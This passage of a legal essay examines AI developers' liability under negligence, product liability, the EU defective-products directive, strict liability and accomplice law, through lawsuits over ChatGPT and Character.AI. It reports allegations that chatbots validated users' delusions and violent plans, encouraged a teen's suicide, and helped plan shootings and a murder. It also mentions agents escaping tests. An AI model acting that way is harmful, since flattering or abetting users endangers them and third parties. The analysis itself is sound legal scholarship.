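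OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn depends on the danger having come entirely from someone else. The plaintiffs dispute this. Gebala's complaint, as NPR quotes it, alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". If OpenAI helped to create the danger, it had an ordinary duty of care, and the plaintiffs do not need to prove a special relationship.

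The California Supreme Court accepted an argument like this in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to catch him, and one forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. The court held that the station had created the risk itself by encouraging them to race, and upheld the verdict against it.

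Later courts have been reluctant to extend *Weirum*. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court relied on the constitutional protection of free speech and contrasted a recording with the radio station's live appeals to listeners in *Weirum*. A chatbot is much more like the live broadcast than the recording, because it responds to one person's stated plans. That difference bears on an objection from Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, who told NPR that the case is really about speech and questioned whether such lawsuits are the right way to regulate it.

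The chat logs should show how far the comparison with *Weirum* holds. If the chatbot improved an ammunition device for someone who kept talking about shootings, it increased the danger. If it instead refused almost everything and recommended counselling, it did not, so the plaintiffs could rely only on OpenAI's silence and would need one of the other exceptions.

### Comparison with command responsibility

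Some of the alleged facts closely resemble the failures for which tribunals convict commanders.

| Element of command responsibility | Tumbler Ridge, as the plaintiffs describe it | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| A subordinate commits an international crime | A customer commits murder | No |
| The superior can prevent or punish the crime | OpenAI can close an account and inform the police, but cannot keep the user from other services or from guns | Partly |
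| The superior knows or should know | Investigators identify a credible threat and pass a recommendation up to management | Yes |
| The superior fails to take reasonable steps | Management bans the account and rejects the advice to call the police | Yes, if the advice was sound |

The complaints allege a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). This language is similar to the conscious disregard test for civilian superiors. On the plaintiffs' account, the information reached people with the authority to act on it, and they chose not to.

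But the shooter was nobody's subordinate. The hierarchy in this case was inside OpenAI, and the investigators at the bottom of it committed no crime.

The two bodies of law also differ over who has to be at fault. A prosecutor would have to trace the recommendation to a particular superior, so it would matter a great deal whether Lehane, Kwon or Altman saw it. A negligence claim against OpenAI does not depend on which of them saw it, because the company is responsible for decisions any of its employees make at work. The dispute over Lehane matters more for the claims against Altman personally, and for how a jury would view the company's motives.

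Negligence is also more flexible about the missing relationship between developer and user, because courts have recognised duties for therapists, bars, gun sellers and a radio station. A judge who thought OpenAI should have called the police could extend one of these duties to OpenAI.

### The case for relying on negligence

Most legal scholars who write about AI have favoured alternatives to negligence, such as strict liability or product liability. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) instead gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main source of tort liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT.

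Its central argument is that these models do too many different things for specialised rules to cover. Product liability, for example, concerns things that companies sell or distribute, so it may not apply when a developer lets thieves steal a model's weights, gives the weights away, or causes harm with a model it is using internally, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face intrusion. Negligence can cover all of these cases, as well as what Ramakrishnan calls "careless entrustments of highly dangerous (but nondefective) models", where the model works as intended but the developer lets the wrong people use it.

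The other main argument for negligence is that it lets a court weigh a model's benefits when deciding whether a precaution was reasonable. Foundation models help many people who never pay the developer, and a developer that had to pay for every harm but got no credit for these benefits might hold back useful abilities. This is a good reason to prefer negligence for decisions about releasing a model. It has less force in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because calling the police about one user would not have deprived anyone else of ChatGPT, though a policy of calling often would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

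Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law leaves gaps. It generally compensates people for physical injury, but for financial loss or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness led its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer could have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". The proposed solution is a wider duty, which would require developers to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

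The same limit could be a problem for some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. The families of the dead and people with gunshot wounds have suffered the kind of damage negligence law most readily recognises, but witnesses with psychological injuries face stricter rules. British Columbia is claiming public expenses, and American courts have often refused to let governments recover the cost of emergency services from whoever caused the emergency. Ramakrishnan's wider duty would not clearly help any of them, because it concerns the actions of AI agents and the shooter was a person.

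It is also hard to prove carelessness when only the developer knows how it built and tested the model. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from the model's behaviour alone if that behaviour was clearly flawed, for instance if a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the behaviour caused the injury. This would make it easier to sue over what ChatGPT said to Van Rootselaar, but the plaintiffs would still need OpenAI's internal records to prove that the company was careless in deciding to keep quiet about it.

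Ramakrishnan's most serious reservation applies to any liability that depends on what a company knew. Developers discover most of the risks of their own models, and the prospect of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate those risks or disclose them. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation in which government bodies or independent experts check that developers are looking for dangers and reducing them. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, much of the plaintiffs' evidence exists because OpenAI had filters that flagged Van Rootselaar's account and investigators who read the messages. A competitor that never looked at its users' conversations would have known nothing about Van Rootselaar and would have had a better defence, unless the law also required it to look.

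## Product liability for a model's design and warnings

Product liability partly closes the gap that favours a developer who never looks, because the court examines the product more than the company's conduct. Under this form of strict liability, someone injured when the guard flies off a power saw must prove that the saw was defective when the maker sold it and that the defect caused her injury, but she does not have to find out which engineer was careless. In California even a bystander can bring such a claim, so the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could do so without proving a special relationship between OpenAI and the shooter.

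### Dangerous designs and missing warnings

A manufacturing defect is a flaw in how a particular unit was made, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every unit has it. Design defects matter more for AI, since everyone who uses a particular model gets the same one.

California's Supreme Court set out two tests for defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Neither test requires proof that the maker knew of the danger. Many other states count only foreseeable risks and require the claimant to identify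 a reasonable alternative design, which makes their rule much more like negligence.

A chatbot with an alternative design might agree with users less readily, or end a conversation that keeps returning to killing someone. A company's own experiments would often be the best evidence that such a design was possible. If a developer tested a version that encouraged fewer delusions but released another because users preferred it, a jury could compare the two.

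A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker did not warn of a risk that users would not discover for themselves. This duty to warn differs from the therapist's duty in *Tarasoff*, which was to protect someone from a dangerous person. A product warning is about the product and normally goes to its user, so it is a weak remedy for downstream misuse. A notice that a chatbot may encourage violent plans would not deter a user who wanted encouragement, though it might matter a good deal to a parent deciding whether a teenager should have the app.

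### What the maker knew and what science knew

A claimant can usually plead failure to warn in two ways. One is negligence, which requires her to show that the maker knew or should have known of the risk and that a reasonable maker would have warned of it.

California's strict version comes from *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), in which an electrician sued over asbestos exposure at a shipyard. The state's Supreme Court held that a maker is liable only for risks that were known, or knowable from the best generally recognised scientific knowledge, when it distributed the product. If the risk was knowable, the maker cannot avoid liability by showing that a reasonable company might have thought it too small to warn about.

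Suppose university researchers establish that long conversations with a certain kind of chatbot make delusions worse, and a small developer never reads their work. In a negligence case, the jury would ask whether a reasonable developer would have read it. Under *Anderson*, that question does not matter because the risk was knowable. This is stricter than any version of command responsibility, which at most requires a commander to find out what his own troops are doing.

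The rule is harder to apply when outsiders cannot study the product properly. Scientists could test asbestos without the manufacturers' help, but a developer may be the only organisation able to examine an unreleased model. If it tests the model and finds a danger, it has actual knowledge, but if it runs no test, it can argue that science had not recognised the danger. The claimant's best reply is that the danger was knowable because established methods would have revealed it, even though nobody had applied them to this model. Courts would need to accept that reply for the strict rule to cover a developer who chose not to test.

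### Dangers that emerge after release

A maker's duty to warn can continue after the sale. General Motors learned soon after selling its 1953 Buicks that their power brakes could fail. It told dealers to repair any that came in, but did not tell the owners. A mechanic later drove one of the Buicks inside a garage, the brakes failed, and the car crushed a colleague's leg. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), Michigan's Supreme Court held that the company should have warned the owners.

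The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a later edition of the summary of American law that covers voluntary undertakings, bases this duty on what a reasonable seller would do. The seller must have known, or reasonably should have known, of a substantial risk. A court also considers whether the seller can identify the people at risk, whether they are likely to be unaware of the danger and able to act on a warning, and whether the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

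A developer that hosts its model would find it hard to argue that warning users is too costly or difficult. It can put a warning on every user's screen the same day, whereas a car maker has to trace owners who may have moved or sold the car. It can also change the model for everyone at once, so a jury might think a warning alone was not enough. Arguably, the company supplies its product anew in each conversation, in which case the ordinary duty to warn would apply and would cover every risk knowable on that day. The developer of an open-weight model can post a notice where people download it, but may not know who already has a copy.

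### Whether a chatbot is a product

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product, which is disputed. American courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, picked and ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products because people use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product. A chatbot resembles both a book and a technical tool, since it is software whose output is mostly words.

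The first major ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. According to the complaint, his mental health declined severely and he fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the character's replies had encouraged him.

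In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

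Eric Goldman, who has also questioned the Tumbler Ridge suits, disputes this distinction in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025). He thinks product liability should cover only physical goods, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it shows people. He also questions whether a warning would have reached the mother, since her son was the one using the app.

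Goldman is right that the line is blurred, but a more useful one would separate isolated errors from tendencies that training has produced. A single piece of bad advice resembles the error in the mushroom book. A tendency to agree with deluded users in conversation after conversation is a property of the software rather than an idea, even though a jury would have to read the conversations to find it.

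*Garcia* also matters for developers whose models other companies build into their products. Conway let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had made a component, because it had allegedly built the underlying model, helped to integrate it into the app and supplied computing services. Goldman fears that any developer could become strictly liable for whatever a deployer does with its model, and that developers would respond by refusing to supply outside businesses. The claim against Google was narrower because Google had allegedly participated substantially in the app. A developer that only sells access to a model would have a better defence.

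No jury tested any of this. Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several suits in January 2026 (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Conway's court then dismissed *Garcia*, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Her order therefore remains one trial judge's early view, which other judges need not follow.

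### One chatbot and two risks

The lawsuits over Stein-Erik Soelberg show that a claimant may have to specify precisely what the developer knew. Soelberg lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Over several months he spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly supported his belief that his family was spying on him and that people were trying to assassinate him. On 5 August 2025 he killed his mother and then himself.

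His mother's executor sued OpenAI in a California state court that December, and his own estate sued in federal court later that month. Both claimed defective design and failure to warn. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's "sycophancy", its tendency to agree with users, and memory features that carried his delusions from one conversation to the next. His estate argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions and so put the user's family in danger. It also alleges that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its safety protocols before launching GPT-4o, the version he used.

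On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the estate's federal case or pause it until the state case was over. He explained why the state case might not settle the federal one. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that failure to warn depends on the defendants' knowledge, "actual or constructive", of the risk. The risk that Soelberg would hurt himself might differ from the risk that he would hurt his mother. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product or was defective.

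The Yugoslavia tribunal's judges made a similar distinction when they held that a prison commander who knew of beatings did not necessarily have reason to know of torture. If OpenAI had evidence that long conversations led some users to harm themselves, that evidence would help Soelberg's estate more than his mother's. Her executor would want evidence that the chatbot had turned users against people around them.

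In another respect, product liability requires much less specific knowledge than command responsibility does. The maker has to know of a kind of danger, but not which customer will suffer it. A company that is practically certain its model will worsen some users' delusions cannot excuse its failure to warn by saying it did not know about a particular user, such as Soelberg. Product liability therefore fits a decision to release a model better than "reason to know" does.

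### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. The widow of one of those killed alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Reese Gourley, a student he shot, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026, seeking compensation and punitive damages (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

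Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the shooting. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information it provided.

These suits will severely test Conway's distinction. The plaintiff in *Garcia* could point to missing age checks, which have little to do with what the characters said, but the harm alleged in the Florida State cases is much more closely tied to the content of the answers. If ChatGPT gave the gunman only the sort of facts found in a library, OpenAI's comparison with a book is strong. The plaintiffs would do better to argue that the software should have detected the danger in the questions taken together. The time when a campus building is busiest is harmless information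 on its own, but a system that gives it to someone who has just been discussing a shooting is arguably defective in design.

Other cases may involve a chatbot doing more than supplying facts. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband and get away with it. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to users or people around them. The number of suits also makes it likely that judges will disagree before any appeals court settles the matter.

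### Free speech

A developer can argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its chatbot's output even if the chatbot is a product. In *Garcia*, the defendants relied mainly on users' right to receive speech. Conway let them invoke that right, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

This was the most criticised part of her order. Goldman thinks it plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together, though he also thinks the defendants confused matters by not saying who was speaking. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls the ruling unfortunate. The free speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, objects that Conway's analysis was cursory and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

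The critics are probably right that the output is speech, but the First Amendment does not protect all speech. Courts can still punish fraud and threats, for example. A claim about age checks may also survive. Goldman argued in May 2025 that an app cannot be defective for lacking them, because the government could not constitutionally require them online. The following month, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That decision does not extend to every chatbot, but it shows that such requirements can be constitutional.

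In the Florida State litigation, the widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her argument is stronger for claims about how OpenAI trained and monitored ChatGPT than for claims that the company is liable for an accurate answer that someone misused.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a victim generally cannot sue a social network over another user's post. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to this protection because the model writes the answer. Under the statute, anyone who is even partly responsible for creating information is its provider. Generating a new paragraph seems to qualify, even if the developer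 argues that the answer merely reworks the user's prompt and material from the internet.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which the case-law database Midpage summarises, would help claimants even if a judge gave developers some protection. Parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast a user was moving, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because it concerned Snap's own design.

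*Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) more directly concerns what a company should do with a warning. Two men used a networking site for models to find women, lured them to fake auditions and raped them. The site's owner had allegedly learned about the men from an outside source and told nobody. The same appeals court allowed a failure-to-warn claim to proceed because the alleged duty came from what the company knew and did not require it to monitor or remove user posts. The court did not decide whether the company owed that duty.

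A developer's knowledge often comes from reading its users' messages, so the second case may not directly help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. It would help more if a relative or the police had alerted the company to a dangerous user.

### A user's criminal misuse

OpenAI's argument about criminal use has support in ordinary product law. A kitchen knife is not defective just because someone can stab a person with it. But makers also have to consider foreseeable misuse, which can include crimes. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for help with violence has shown that it foresees such requests.

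Foreseeability alone does not prove a defect, since a knife maker can also foresee stabbings. But a developer can make a chatbot refuse many dangerous requests and still leave it useful, while nobody can design a useful kitchen knife that is unable to cut people. A claimant would do best to show that a feasible change would have stopped the chatbot from helping this user without blocking many legitimate requests. If no such change existed, the criminal alone should bear the responsibility.

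### Europe's new directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still debating. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The older rules still govern products already on sale, but a model can count as a new product if its maker substantially modifies it through an update.

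The directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats a company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

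Developers may still raise the old argument about ideas, because the directive also provides that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper, which had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes. A developer could say that dangerous advice from a chatbot is also information. The claimant would answer that the software caused the damage by the way it ran, which is the type of harm the directive is meant to cover.

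#### Control over the product

Control over the product is central to the directive, whereas command responsibility requires control over people. A maker keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates. During that time, it cannot escape liability by proving that a defect in its software arose after release, or that the problem was only a missing safety update. A company that hosts its own model always has this control. That does not make the company a user's superior under command responsibility, but it is enough to extend the company's responsibility under the directive.

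The treatment of open-weight models is less clear. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights could be exempt, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells would be liable for that product. A commercial developer that gives weights away to attract paying customers would have trouble claiming the exemption. A deployer that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer itself.

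#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but in several situations the court presumes part of the case unless the developer disproves it.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
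|---|---|
| The developer did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable or ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
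| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The rule on safety requirements also covers products that lack legally required logging. A developer that deliberately kept no records could therefore be worse off than one that kept them, the reverse of its position in an ordinary negligence case. The claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI system works.

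#### The state of scientific knowledge

In Europe, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was in its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the developer itself knew. This resembles California's "known or knowable" rule, except that the European defence puts the burden of proof on the maker and covers design as well as warnings. A developer still controls a hosted model after release, so it cannot rely on the state of knowledge at launch if researchers exposed the problem a year later. Member states may remove the defence for specific types of product where the public interest justifies it.

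#### Other people's crimes

Under the directive, a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability when that act and a defect together cause the damage. Its example is a person who exploits a security flaw. If a court found ChatGPT defective, OpenAI could not reduce what it owed a victim by blaming the gunman.

Establishing the defect would be harder. The directive's recitals, which explain its articles, describe foreseeable use as including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or a child's behaviour. When they discuss obvious malfunctions, they refer to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Planning a murder is neither lawful nor reasonable, but a claimant could reply that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to help with one, since the list of factors a court considers is open-ended.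 European courts' choice between these readings will determine whether the directive does much for victims of downstream misuse.

The directive would not help Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim, property and data used for professional purposes are excluded, and a maker is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in other claims, but it later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss renewed calls for legislation after incidents in which AI agents caused harm during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president are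 divided over reviving such rules.

### The case for strict liability without a defect

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil goes further, arguing that courts should treat the development of some advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. A company that blasts rock is strictly liable for the damage, and the victim does not have to prove that the explosives were defective.

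His main argument is that negligence liability depends on whether a developer missed a precaution that a court can identify. Nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe, so a developer might follow the best available practice and still expose the public to a serious risk. Victims would bear that risk under negligence, while strict liability would shift it to the developer and give the developer a financial reason to do more safety research or delay a release.

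Ordinary damages could not deter the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets and insurance. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been much worse. If the case revealed a risk of mass casualties, for example, the award would reflect that risk. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

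One objection to strict liability is that it penalises careful developers, because a company that tested its model thoroughly would pay the same for a given injury as one that tested nothing. Weil can answer that the careful company should cause fewer injuries and so pay less overall. This is persuasive when the developer's precautions largely determine how much harm occurs, as they do when its own agents escape from a test, but less so for misuse, where the total harm also depends on how many people use the model and what they intend. A very safe model with a billion users could lead to more claims than a dangerous one with a thousand, and as Ramakrishnan points out, the developer is not paid for most of the good its model does.

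The *Restatement (Third)* calls an activity abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and only if it is not in common use. A user who plans a murder with a chatbot is not taking reasonable care, and chatbot use is very common, so neither condition is met. Training and testing powerful agents is much closer to blasting, a standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity.

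Strict liability has an advantage over any rule based on what a developer should have known, because ignorance is no defence and the company gains less by avoiding tests. But test results could still help a victim prove that the model caused the injury, or support punitive damages, so liability could still discourage companies from investigating their models, as Ramakrishnan worries.

### Bills to widen or limit liability

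Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would largely end the dispute in *Garcia* and the Florida State cases. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish specified information about their models. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

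The RISE Act would reward disclosure, which addresses the fear that liability makes companies secretive. But it assumes that a trained professional can catch the model's mistakes, and the users in the suits against OpenAI and Character.AI were mostly private individuals. If developers had the same protection when private individuals use their models, victims would lose their claim against the developer, and no competent person would be responsible instead.

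Florida's attorney general, who has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State shooting, also wants a state law on chatbots' role in crimes. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that the law would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots participate in criminal activity. If accurately answering a criminal's questions counted as participation, the law would amount to strict liability for misuse. If the company also had to know what the user was planning, liability would be hard to prove for most of the same reasons as in the Florida State plaintiffs' case.

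## Aiding and abetting, where "should have known" is not enough

Florida law, like nearly every legal system, has a rule of accomplice liability, which lets a court convict someone who aids or encourages another person's crime as if they had committed it themselves. A woman who drives a friend to his victim's house, knowing that he means to kill, is guilty of murder. She can be convicted even if she has no authority over him and his crime is an ordinary one, so accomplice liability avoids two of the main obstacles to applying command responsibility to AI developers.

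But the mental element is much harder to prove. An accomplice must contribute to the crime, although the crime need not have depended on her help. She must also know about the crime, and many legal systems require that she intend to further it. A woman who drives her friend to a killing without knowing the plan is not an accomplice, even if anyone else would have guessed it from the rifle on the back seat. Constructive knowledge is therefore not enough, though wilful blindness may be. A developer that was merely careless should win an aiding and abetting case, even if the same facts might well make it liable for negligence.

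### Social networks and a terrorist attack

On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under an American statute that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit members and raise money, and that the companies knew this but failed to remove many of the accounts. They also alleged that the companies' algorithms recommended ISIS videos to people likely to watch them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

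The suit was civil, but Justice Clarence Thomas drew heavily on criminal law, which requires an accomplice to take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". He discussed an earlier case about Linda Hamilton, who lived with a burglar and kept the books for his trade in stolen goods. The burglar killed a man during a break-in when Hamilton was not there, and she may not have known about it. A court still held her liable for the killing because she had knowingly helped with every burglary by turning the loot into usable money, and violence was a foreseeable result.

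The social networks had done nothing comparable. They gave ISIS the same service as everyone else and then, in Thomas's words, "at most allegedly stood back and watched". He treated this as a failure to act, which rarely makes anyone an accomplice unless they had a separate duty to act. The family had identified no such duty. Even if the companies had one, he wrote, breaching it would not have made their distant inaction knowing and substantial assistance with this attack. Command responsibility, by contrast, punishes commanders for breaching a duty to act.

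*Taamneh* leaves some room for claims against AI developers. Thomas wrote that a court can infer a guilty mind more readily as the help becomes more direct and extraordinary. The family had not alleged that the gunman used any of the platforms, or that ISIS used them to plan the attack. Thomas also left open whether selling a terrorist group a sufficiently dangerous product could amount to abetting a foreseeable attack. A model that gives substantial help with making a weapon might be such a product, if the developer knew who the customer was.

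### Gun makers, an internet provider and Cisco

In 2025 the justices applied the same reasoning to Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, including ordinary negligence claims, so Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. A federal appeals court had let some of the claims proceed, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*.

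Justice Elena Kagan wrote the unanimous opinion reversing that decision, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of it. She had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. She accepted that the manufacturers could plausibly do more to identify those dealers and stop supplying them. But Mexico had not pointed to any particular illegal sale, and the manufacturers sold to independent distributors rather than directly to the dealers. Kagan thought Mexico had alleged little more than the family in *Taamneh* had.

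For contrast, she described a 1943 case in which the Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied a small-town doctor who was illegally distributing narcotics. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales was sending this one 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much. It went beyond tolerating a suspicious customer by pushing him to buy more, with discounts on his largest orders and high-pressure sales methods, even though the federal narcotics bureau had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

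Cox Communications, an internet provider, knew much more about individual customers than the gun makers did. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), Sony and other music companies relied on more than 163,000 notices of piracy by Cox's subscribers. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for the revenue while cutting off customers who did not pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion.

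On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) quotes Thomas ruling out liability based only on "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it".

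*Cox* is a copyright case, so it does not determine who is an accomplice to murder. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but argued that other forms of secondary liability remain possible, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). Still, Cox won even though the music companies' notices concerned particular subscribers, which weakens the argument that flagging an account is enough to make a developer complicit in what its user does next.

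The product described in the allegations against Cisco Systems sounded much more tailored. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that allowed the Chinese government to identify and apprehend them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). But the decision, on 23 June, was about whether the plaintiffs had a right to sue at all. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* reports that the justices held, six to three, that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreign victims of abuses had relied on. They also held, eight to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting.

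A company that adapted an AI model to help a foreign police force hunt down a minority would therefore have a defence to aiding-and-abetting claims under those two statutes, whatever it knew. *Cisco* does not make supplying such a system innocent or prevent a prosecution under another law.

### When a supplier becomes an accomplice

Under *Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox*, a company that offers everyone the same service does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers misuse it, even if it could do more to stop them. It becomes one only if it also promotes the wrongdoing, such as by encouraging it, giving the offender special treatment or designing the service for illegal use.

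This rule gives a developer a strong defence for releasing a general-purpose model, but it fits a chatbot's individual answers less well. Thomas emphasised that the social networks mostly transmitted what other people had written, using algorithms that appeared indifferent to its content. A chatbot writes its own answers, and Thomas's list of ways to become an accomplice includes advising someone on how to commit the crime. It is therefore harder for the developer than it was for Twitter to argue that it did nothing, but the developer can argue just as strongly that nobody at the company meant to help.

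### The supplier of Zyklon B

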